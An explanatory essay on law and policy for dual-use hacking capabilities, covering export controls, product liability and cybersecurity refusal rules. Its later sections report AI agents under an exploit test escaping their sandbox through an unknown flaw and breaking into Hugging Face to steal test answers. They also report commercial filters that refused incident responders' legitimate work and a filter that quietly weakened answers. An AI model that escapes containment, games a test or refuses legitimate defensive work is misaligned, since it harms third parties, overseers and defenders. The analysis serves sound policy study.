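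The laws on tools do not help much with piracy either. A pirated Beacon has the same function as a licensed one, and its developer made it for lawful testing. Under the German court's reasoning, it might be outside section 202c unless someone had modified it to commit crimes. A criminal who used it to break into a system would still be guilty of the break-in, but the damage would already have happened.

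In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among healthcare organizations, to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run pirated copies of Fortra's hacking tool, Cobalt Strike. Their case relied partly on copyright. An unlicensed copy infringes copyright whatever its user intends, so they did not have to prove each user's intent.

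Police then took up the same work in an operation that Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. In one week of June 2024, they reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593 of them (86%) by the end of the week. In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies it could observe had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains and were taking servers down, on average, less than a week after detecting them in the US and less than two weeks after detecting them worldwide.

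This is a substantial achievement, especially since legitimate customers lost nothing. But the figures measure copies and servers, not break-ins. A criminal who loses a server can set up another with the same copy of the software. Criminals can also switch to similar tools, and some have moved to Sliver, which is free and open-source, so there is no licence to enforce. The share of lost Cobalt Strike use that moved to other tools is unknown, but if it were half, an 80% fall would mean a net fall of only 40%.

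### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. It is not legally binding, so each country writes the controls into national law. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and the new control was meant to let officials stop such sales.

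The definition has two parts, both about function. The software must be specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The last phrase fairly describes what exploits do, including the FreeBSD exploit that Claude Mythos Preview wrote. The definition does not mention permission, so it covers exploits written by testers as well as those written by criminals.

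The drafters did try to limit the effect. They exempted some ordinary tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes. They also limited the controls to the technology for developing intrusion software and the products that create, deliver or operate it, such as the console from which a police force runs its spyware. They did not control the intrusion software itself. Spyware companies sell these consoles, so the rule still covered its intended target.

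The control on technology covered much more. "Technology" in export law includes technical information, and a good report of a vulnerability often explains how to exploit it. A researcher in Texas who sent such a report to a software maker in Germany could be exporting a controlled item. A company that discussed an exploit with a foreign employee in its American office could be too, because US law treats the discussion as an export to the employee's country.

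In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring licences to export hacking tools to any country except Canada. Under the proposal, it would normally have refused licences for products that included exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received almost 300 comments, many of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Researchers pointed out that attackers could exploit a flaw while its discoverer waited for permission to report it. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of legal uncertainty around the controls.

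Under the proposal, a researcher might also have needed a licence to send an exploit privately to the one company able to fix the flaw, but could have posted it publicly without one, because US export controls generally do not apply to published information. Under British and German law, by contrast, open publication puts the bank's tester at the greatest legal risk.

The US did not adopt the proposal and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017, they agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means sharing or analysing a vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members also narrowed the control on products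 that operate intrusion software, so that it applied only to those that command and control it.

The exemptions made the rule depend on purpose again, not only on what the software does. The same exploit and explanation are exempt if a researcher sends them to the software's maker for repair, but controlled if the researcher sends them to a spyware company that wants to use the exploit. An official can no longer tell whether an exploit is controlled by examining the file alone.

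The US finally issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. The rule created a licence exception that lets companies export many controlled cybersecurity items to most countries without applying for a licence. Exports to some governments, and to many private customers in countries such as China and Russia, still need one. The exception is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorization. This condition resembles the British test of what a supplier believes.

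| What a US researcher does with details of a working exploit | 2015 proposal | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sends them to the software's maker in Germany for repair | Licence | No licence |
| Sends them to a German security company for testing | Licence | No licence, unless the researcher has reason to expect unauthorized use |
| Sells them to a spyware company in China | Licence | Licence |
| Publishes them | No licence | No licence |

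Under the 2021 rule, officials choose which items to look at by their function, but whether an exporter needs permission depends on the purpose, the destination and what the exporter knows. This burdens researchers far less, although Happe and colleagues note continuing criticism that export controls, including the European Union's, hinder bug bounties and the sharing of vulnerabilities across borders. A large company can pay lawyers to work out which exception applies, but an independent researcher may decide not to send the report.

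The benefit is harder to judge. European countries adopted the 2013 controls before the US did, and in 2016 Italy used its licensing powers to withdraw the general export permission of Hacking Team, a spyware company, which then needed individual approval for sales outside the European Union. So the controls gave a government some power over the kind of seller they were meant for. But when the US acted against the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in November 2021, it put the company by name on a trade blacklist, which did not require defining intrusion software.

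### The comparison with encryption

Critics of these controls often compare them with the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief of the company Aisle, says those restrictions "primarily delayed defenders" and warns that limits on AI models could do the same. Baloo offers no evidence for this in the interview, but the history of the encryption restrictions provides some.

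For much of that decade, the US treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption software only if it used weak keys, often limited to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995, a French researcher using ordinary workstations and two larger machines took about eight days to find the key protecting a message from Netscape's international browser. American customers could use a version with 128-bit keys, which nobody could have broken this way.

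Foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. The mathematics was public, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. But the weak encryption made for export remained in software long after anyone needed it, and in 2015 researchers discovered an attack, called FREAK, that could force modern browsers and servers to use it. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable.

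This is good evidence that controls on security technology can hurt defenders for a very long time, but weaker evidence that the controls fail to hinder their targets. The US government wanted its intelligence agencies to read foreign communications, and delaying the spread of strong encryption by several years may have helped them a great deal. Products with strong encryption were available abroad, but most people used whatever came with their browser. Nobody can observe how quickly encryption would have spread without the controls.

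Exploits also differ from encryption in that they break someone else's protection, while encryption mainly protects its user. The government worried that encryption would protect the wrong people too. A rule that delays encryption leaves everyone more exposed, but a rule that delays exploits might leave people less exposed if it affects attackers more than defenders. The encryption controls also made companies ship a weaker product to foreign customers, whether or not those customers were likely to misuse it. Vetting users, as Fortra does, gives those who pass the full-strength product.

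Controlled encryption products were also unusually easy to replace. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description and run it on a home computer. A foreign competitor cannot reproduce a leading AI model from a textbook, because training one takes enormous computing power. However, the tests that Commey cites suggest that an open-weight model may catch up within months. Baloo accepts that restrictions on AI models can raise costs and slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but thinks they hurt security teams more than attackers. The encryption controls cannot settle that question, because they mostly delayed people who were trying to protect their own messages.

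## Liability for products that cannot be made safe

Criminal laws and export controls are meant to keep a hacking tool away from people who would misuse it. Tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation, determines who pays for the harm after someone has misused it. In the US, tort law is mostly state law, and judges have long had to decide cases about products that are dangerous because of what makes them useful.

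Courts often rely on the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and lawyers that publishes summaries of court-made law called Restatements. A Restatement binds nobody until a court or legislature adopts it, but section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, was unusually influential. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, reports that 37 states adopted the section's version of strict product liability. "Strict" means that a seller can be liable even after taking all possible care. But the product must be in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, so liability depends heavily on what that phrase means.

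### Good whiskey and the rabies vaccine

The drafters explained "unreasonably dangerous" in a note called comment i, which InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints. The term covers a product that is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with ordinary knowledge, would expect. Whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is unreasonably dangerous, but good whiskey is not, although it makes some people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics.

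By this test, a model sold for its ability to write exploits is not defective when it writes one, because the buyer got what they expected. But the test depends only on the buyer's expectations. A criminal might use the exploit to shut down a hospital whose patients never bought the model and had no expectations of it.

Comment k covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which often did serious damage but was given for a disease that was invariably fatal (*Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm*, The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, 2002). The seller of such a product escapes strict liability by preparing it properly and giving a proper warning. Arkansas treats this as a defence requiring proof that no feasible alternative design would achieve the product's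 purpose at less risk (Bates and Jackson, 2023).

The definition of an unavoidably unsafe product is close to that of an inseparable capability. But a patient who takes a vaccine accepts the risk in return for the benefit, and can refuse it after hearing the warning. When a model writes exploits, defenders get much of the benefit while a stranger may suffer the harm. A warning would not deter a criminal, since it would only confirm that the exploit works. The drafters also noted that many unavoidably unsafe drugs can legally be sold only to doctors or on prescription, and this kind of check on the customer is easier to apply to AI than a warning is.

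### The search for a safer design

The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, replaced the test of what buyers expect with a comparison between designs. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted this rule, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they intended courts to compare the product with a safer version of the same kind of product, not to decide whether that kind of product does more harm than good overall. Taking the alcohol out of whiskey would protect people who abuse it but destroy its value to everyone else, so alcohol-free whiskey is not an alternative design.

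Twerski and Henderson reviewed each state's law and found that nearly all states require a plaintiff in an ordinary design case to offer a plausible alternative design to reach a jury. They were defending their own rule, and some courts still describe the law differently. In *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, Clune (2024) finds that about half the states have dropped or restricted the older consumer expectations test, so it keeps some role in the others.

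The drafters left one narrow exception in comment e, where they accept that a court might someday find a design "manifestly unreasonable", meaning so dangerous and of so little use that it is defective even without a safer alternative. Twerski and Henderson admit that they added the exception under pressure from critics. Supporters of holding whole categories of product defective argue that buyers underestimate some risks, and that liability would make the most dangerous products scarcer and spread the cost of injuries through higher prices. Toke replies that courts are badly placed to judge whether society should have cigarettes or handguns. By Toke's count, courts had accepted liability for a whole category three times, and legislatures had overridden them each time.

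Twerski and Henderson found no court that had used comment e to condemn a product category in the comment's first ten years, although Toke had also feared that the exception would displace the rule. One dissenting judge wanted to apply it to bullets designed to open into sharp claws inside the body, and an Iowa court refused to apply it to a trampoline. Comment e is unlikely to apply to a model that finds and helps to fix thousands of software flaws, because such a model is far more useful than either product.

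### Applying the test to a model that writes exploits

Suppose a criminal gets an exploit from a model that runs on its developer's servers, and uses it to disable a hospital's computers. A patient is injured because treatment stops, and sues the developer.

The patient must first persuade the court that the model is a product, and it is uncertain whether software counts as one. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes an encouraging precedent, Garcia v. Character.AI, in which the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer proceed. The patient should easily be able to show that the risk was foreseeable, since AI companies know that criminals use their models.

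Next, the patient needs a safer design, and might propose a model that cannot write exploits. The developer would answer that this is a different product, because defenders such as the FreeBSD researchers need working exploits. Twerski and Henderson cite a 2008 New York case in which a similar argument succeeded. The court held that light cigarettes were no substitute for regular ones, so the claim amounted to an attack on all regular cigarettes. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, since most of its customers never ask for an exploit. But if the ability to write exploits comes from general coding skill, as Anthropic's researchers believe, removing that ability would make the assistant worse for ordinary programmers too.

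Plaintiffs have an easier time when a product's hazard can be separated from its benefit. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicidal users. The plaintiffs propose firm refusals on self-harm as the safer design, which would not make the chatbot a different product.

The injured patient would therefore do better to propose controls on the capability's use, such as identity checks or monitoring that cuts off suspicious accounts, than changes to the capability itself. When the developer runs the model itself, these controls are arguably part of the design. In the earlier decision model, a gate that kept 80% of the good use and stopped 70% of the bad was worth more than full access, so a jury could reasonably find that a developer should have had one.

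The patient also has to show that the gate would probably have prevented this injury. If no blocked attacker finds another tool, the chance that it would have is 70%. If 40% of them do, the gate prevents only 42% of attacks. The gate would still be worth having, with a net value of 45.2 against 40 for full access, but a patient who knew nothing more about the attacker would lose. On these numbers, the patient's case fails once about 29% of blocked attackers switch tools, while the gate remains worthwhile until 52% do. With evidence that this attacker had tried other models and failed, the patient could still win.

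Warnings would not help much, because the person who would need to act on them is the criminal. A claim that the developer chose its customers carelessly seems more natural, but courts have been wary of such claims. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the Institute's summary of the cases, in which courts ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold a driving licence.

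Some proposed laws would make the patient's case easier. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would declare the most capable AI models to be products. A court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider the developer's access controls, monitoring, and testing for dual-use cyber risks, as well as how well the model's refusals withstood attempts to get around them. Developers would have to keep their records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The bill would also cover open-weight models, because a developer would remain responsible for modifications it should have known the release would enable.

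The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would allow plaintiffs to base claims on a reasonable alternative design but would not require them to, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Legislators who focus on safeguards could expose developers to strict liability for having them. Under the Restatement (Third), a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that developers define many AI safeguards by their goal, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful output that gets through then departs from the design, and the developer is strictly liable for it. A developer with no filter would avoid that particular claim. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and would return to the expectations test, since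 people who have had an adequate warning do not expect a filter to be perfect. This works well for customers, but it is less clear what a hospital patient who never saw the warning should expect.

### When the user commits the wrong

The patient could also argue that the developer shares responsibility for the criminal's act. In the seminar slides *Dual Use*, Hofmann (2026) asks why AI companies would be liable if the makers of Cobalt Strike are not. Two lines of Supreme Court cases are relevant to this, one about copyright and the other about helping someone else break the law.

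The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) restates the two main copyright precedents. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), copyright owners sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people could use it to copy television programmes illegally. The Court ruled for the maker because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. The file-sharing software in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) also had lawful uses, but its distributors had promoted it as a tool for infringement, and the Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducing infringement.

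Almost any inseparable capability passes the Sony test because its benefit is real, and the test does not weigh that benefit against the harm. A model that gave defenders 100 units of benefit would pass whether criminals used it to do 60 units of damage or 600. Under Grokster, a company that advertised its model to criminals would be liable, but one that marketed the same model to security teams would not. Germany's Constitutional Court similarly treated advertising to criminals as evidence of a program's purpose.

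The supplier in *Cox*, an internet provider, knew a good deal about misuse. Over about two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices of infringement on its subscribers' connections. The music companies said Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

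On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service was tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson thought a provider could also be liable under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. They sided with Cox because the notices identified an internet connection but not the person using it.

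The Court had applied that ordinary law in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico. Mexico accused seven American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to traffickers. It needed to prove this because a federal statute otherwise bars many lawsuits against gun makers. Mexico lost 9–0 on 5 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). The Court had little doubt that the makers knew some dealers were selling illegally, but Mexico had not identified particular sales, and the makers sold through distributors they did not control. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" it fails to control (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

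An AI company that knows only that some criminals use its model is in much the same position as the gun makers. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can learn far more than Cox could. It can see the requests, connect them to an account and close the account. If its staff discovered that a customer was attacking a hospital and kept serving that customer, the case would resemble an example in Sotomayor's opinion, in which someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. The majority's stricter rule might not protect the company, because the Cox decision concerns copyright, not hacking or injury.

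Basing liability on what a company knew also gives companies a reason to know less. A developer that monitors its users closely collects evidence that could make it liable, while one that releases an open-weight model usually can't see how people use it.

### Should the maker pay regardless of fault?

Strict liability for misuse would avoid these difficulties about design and knowledge. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, American courts already apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, making even careful people pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan cites two scholars, Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil, who would extend it to advanced AI.

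The argument for strict liability is particularly good for inseparable capabilities. Suppose a model brings a benefit of 100 and a harm of 150, and no alternative design would help. Under section 2(b) the developer pays nothing and has no financial reason to withdraw the model. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw it. Victims would also not have to prove what a reasonable developer should have done, which is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence.

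Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability does not account for benefits that go to other people. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the same lessons helped every honest student. Under negligence, which requires reasonable care, a court can count the students' benefit.

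Defensive security has many such benefits. When a tester uses a model to find a flaw in FreeBSD, everyone who runs FreeBSD becomes safer, but only the tester pays the developer. Suppose the developer earns 30% of the total benefit and can choose full access, the moderate gate described above, or a tight gate that keeps 40% of the good use and 5% of the bad. Assume also that no one switches tools and that, under negligence, a court treats either gate as reasonable care.

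| Policy | Net value to society | Developer's revenue | Profit under strict liability | Profit under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 40 | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Moderate gate | 62 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Tight gate | 37 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

Under strict liability, the developer makes the most money from the tight gate, which is worse for society than no gate. Under negligence, it chooses the moderate gate. If it earned more than 37.5% of the benefit, it would choose the moderate gate under strict liability too. Nobody seems to have measured that share for security work.

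The figures in the negligence column also hold only if the court correctly identifies reasonable care. If a court accepted full access as reasonable, the developer would keep a profit of 30 and have no reason to build a gate. Even when negligence works as intended, attacks that get past the moderate gate cause 18 units of harm, and the developer pays the victims nothing.

Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence standard but does not think it is enough. Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models, and society depends on developers for much of that information. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and disclose these dangers. The Future of Life Institute's bill would address part of this problem by counting inadequate testing against a developer in court.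 But if a developer tested thoroughly, found a danger and released the model anyway, the test results would be future plaintiffs' best evidence against it.

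## Deciding by the request: refusal rules and the Hugging Face break-in

Tort law assigns liability for the damage from an attack after it has happened. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can act earlier, by declining to help. A *refusal rule* is a policy on which requests a model declines. Developers train the rule into the model or enforce it with a filter. Either way, it has to work within seconds, often based only on the user's words.

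### How a model comes to refuse

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually teach a model to refuse requests. The developer writes a detailed policy, and people and AI models produce examples that follow it. The developer then trains the model on these examples so that it refuses similar requests. The developer can also use them to train a *classifier*, a separate program that flags dangerous requests or answers. Because the training works by example, the trained system may refuse requests that the policy's writers would have allowed.

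A filter can limit the help a user gets without refusing the request. Fortune (2026) reports that when the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 catch a question about cybersecurity or biology, they pass it to a less powerful model and notify the user. For requests about developing advanced AI models, Anthropic at first made Fable 5 less effective without notifying the user, although it disclosed the practice in the model's system card, a document describing the model and its safeguards. The company later apologized and decided to make those limits visible. A defender who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may rely on it instead of looking for another tool, as they could after a refusal.

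Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay by the security company where most of Linder's co-authors work, argues that any policy will refuse some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can refuse mostly legitimate users. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It stops 90 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, or about 55 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The filter may still be worthwhile if an attack does far more damage than a refusal.

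Irregular also lists options between allowing a request and refusing it. A company can answer but monitor the user, answer only after checking who the user is, or refuse and keep watching the account.

### Topic, stated intent and technical content

The simplest refusal rule is based on topic and blocks any request about malware or exploits. Defenders work on the same topics as attackers, so the rule blocks their requests too.

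*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. The study gave three models released in 2024 a set of 2,390 such requests, taken from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others.

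The words may not have caused all of that difference, since students who used them may also have made riskier requests. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from such words and from claims of authorization, they did little better than chance, but they did much better using a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, which is more sophisticated than matching keywords but still hinders defenders.

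A rule could instead go by *stated intent*, meaning what users say they want to do. Permission separates a penetration tester from a criminal, but anyone can claim to have it. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned being authorized defenders, compared with 11.6% of those in which they did not. When the researchers removed the claims and resubmitted the requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because a model that refuses once may comply when asked again. The researchers suggest that the models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them.

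Linder and colleagues found that stated intent could also sway models in the other direction. They asked three leading models in two ways to collect passwords and similar secrets from a company's cloud storage and then delete the records of the activity. All three refused the version with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other. Refusing someone who admits to bad intentions is reasonable, since few honest users would admit to them. But the models should also have refused the other version, which would have done the same damage. Three leading models also refused to help someone get around a website's defences against automated copying, which suggests that they were stricter about scraping web pages than about stealing passwords.

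Linder and colleagues would base the decision on *technical content*, meaning what the model would do or explain if it complied. An attacker can easily lie about their purpose, but usually has to describe the task accurately to get useful help.

### Rating a request on five dimensions

Linder and colleagues rate each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
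| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | Non-expert to more than ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
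| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Almost never to routinely |

The request to collect passwords and delete records illustrates the ratings. Experts judged that the model would contribute meaningfully, because it would carry out core steps of a theft. They rated the risk as medium and the complexity as fairly low, since the steps were standard cloud operations. The defensive benefit was limited, and legitimate users would seldom ask for this combination of actions. These ratings are the same whether or not the user admits to stealing.

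To develop the dimensions, security experts wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly malicious and rated each one, ignoring any stated intent. They then looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions, and revised the dimensions until they found no other obvious pairs.

The experts' ratings can distinguish requests that a classification by topic treats as the same. For example, two requests ask how to make a program run automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Both have the same classification in three standard catalogues of attack techniques. On Windows, honest administrators often do this, and antivirus software would probably detect abuse. On the Cisco device, the task is rarer, harder and less likely to be detected, so the experts rated that request higher for risk and complexity and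 lower for legitimate frequency.

The ratings still depend on judgement. Linder and colleagues saw only minor disagreement about how much a request would contribute to an attack, but they call the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommend replacing them with data on what people actually ask. The experts also disagreed about whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes one to three years of experience or more than three.

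### Weighing attack against defence

The ratings feed into two estimates. One is offensive value, which depends on how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success and how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose an answer would raise the chance of a small fraud from 50% to 70%, and the fraud would do 10 units of harm. The answer then adds 2 units of expected harm. If the same answer would raise the chance of an attack on a hospital from 1% to 2%, and that attack would do 1,000 units of harm, the figure for that attack is 10 units. Linder and colleagues would let a developer average the figures for different attacks, which gives 6 here, or use the worst case, which gives 10.

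Defensive value depends on how much an answer helps each defender and how many defenders ask for it. Offensive value is the harm from answering a single attacker, so the two can't be compared directly. If 1,000 defenders each gain 1 unit and each attacker does 10 units of harm, answering everyone does more good than harm only if fewer than 100 attackers ask. None of the five dimensions measures the number of attackers, though Linder and colleagues list it as a possible addition. They rate harm one answer at a time because a few highly capable attackers do a disproportionate share of the damage.

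The technical complexity of a request affects the estimates of both harm and benefit. A simple answer gives an attacker little that a web search wouldn't, so refusing to give it achieves little. An expert answer could turn a novice into a serious threat, but it could also give a small company skills it couldn't afford to hire. A developer that refuses all complex requests prevents both the harm and the benefit.

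The framework leaves the final decision to the developer, who can turn the ratings into a rule. One sample rule allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would block a request to review a company's settings for directing internet traffic and suggest more secure ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is too strict. Two less strict rules use all five dimensions, and both allow the request.

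### Where scanning code becomes hazardous

Linder and colleagues give a series of requests about a private program, each going further than the one before.

| What the user asks the model to do | Contribution to an attack |
|---|---|
| Check the program for syntax errors | None or almost none |
| Check it for common security flaws | Minimal |
| Check it for flaws and write exploits for them | Meaningful |
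| Write the exploits, find vulnerable computers online and attack them | Full or nearly full |

Checking for flaws could help an attacker decide where to look, but it leaves most of the technical work undone. The function becomes hazardous when the user asks for an exploit. The researchers who studied FreeBSD also needed an exploit, so refusing these requests hinders some defensive work.

The fully automated attack is much easier to refuse. A tester hired by a bank doesn't need to search the internet for strangers' computers and break into them. A developer could block that request without hindering defenders much, even if the ability to write exploits can't be separated from its benefit. Requests for exploits that the user might run against either their own system or someone else's are harder to decide, because the developer may not be able to tell which from the request.

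### When harmless pieces add up

An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless. Irregular's example is a port scanner, a program that looks for points where a computer accepts connections. Its parts are a script that goes through a list and code that tries to connect to one point, and either could be a beginner's programming exercise.

Linder and colleagues admit that rating requests one at a time cannot solve this problem. They cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as typical of attacks in which each request may contribute little but the requests together supply decisive parts of the operation. They call their framework "necessary but not sufficient" and want developers to combine it with checks on a user's whole history. Those checks could still miss an attacker who spreads the requests across several accounts or several companies'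 models.

Linder and colleagues also haven't shown how to apply the ratings automatically. Experts can't read every request to a popular model, so a classifier would have to imitate their judgement, and it would make mistakes of its own. Those mistakes would matter most to defenders whose legitimate work consists of many pieces that each look like an attack, as responders at Hugging Face discovered in July 2026.

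### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in while taking a test.

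The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability, so it reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers it uses for customers. The models had no direct access to the internet. They could install software only through a program called Artifactory, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it that let them reach the internet.

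The models then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that was never meant for release, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory.

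The agents got into Hugging Face by uploading specially designed datasets. Hugging Face's servers revealed secret credentials when they processed these datasets, and later ran the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of the system to having administrative control over several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of source code. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to be connected to the test, according to a later Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

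OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They fixed what they had found and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. They did not link their models to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

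Most of this account comes from the two companies involved, but METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the models' behaviour independently and without payment from OpenAI. The security expert Schneier asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI under the country's main computer-crime law. A prosecutor might struggle to prove intent, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in.

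### The blocked investigation

Hugging Face's responders had a log of more than 17,000 events. They needed to work out what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They first tried leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

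The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so the analysis didn't send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face reports that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days.

The intruder had split up, encrypted and compressed much of its data. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decryption. GLM 5.2 helped with the decryption. Without it, the company might have missed some of the credentials it had to replace, and the intruder could have used them to return.

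The responders' requests looked like an attack because they contained the intruder's commands and exploit code. A defender has to submit this material and ask how it works to find out what the intruder did. An attacker whose exploit keeps failing might submit the same text and ask the same question. According to noze, the filters treated analyzing how an exploit works the same as launching one.

Linder's framework would probably have allowed much of the investigation. The experts saw significant defensive benefit in a similar request to search a network log for signs of intrusion. Building a timeline or listing stolen credentials would also contribute little to a new attack. Decoding a hidden exploit is a harder case, because an attacker could use the result. In Campbell and colleagues' tests, the models never refused to analyse a log but refused 34.3% of requests about malware. Hugging Face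 needed to analyse a log full of malicious code, which involved both kinds of request.

The size of the job also made a refusal more likely. Suppose responders divide 17,000 events into 170 batches, and a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each batch, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks at least one is about 82%. The filter is also most likely to block the batches with the clearest signs of an attack, which are probably the ones responders most need to understand.

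### What the refusals cost

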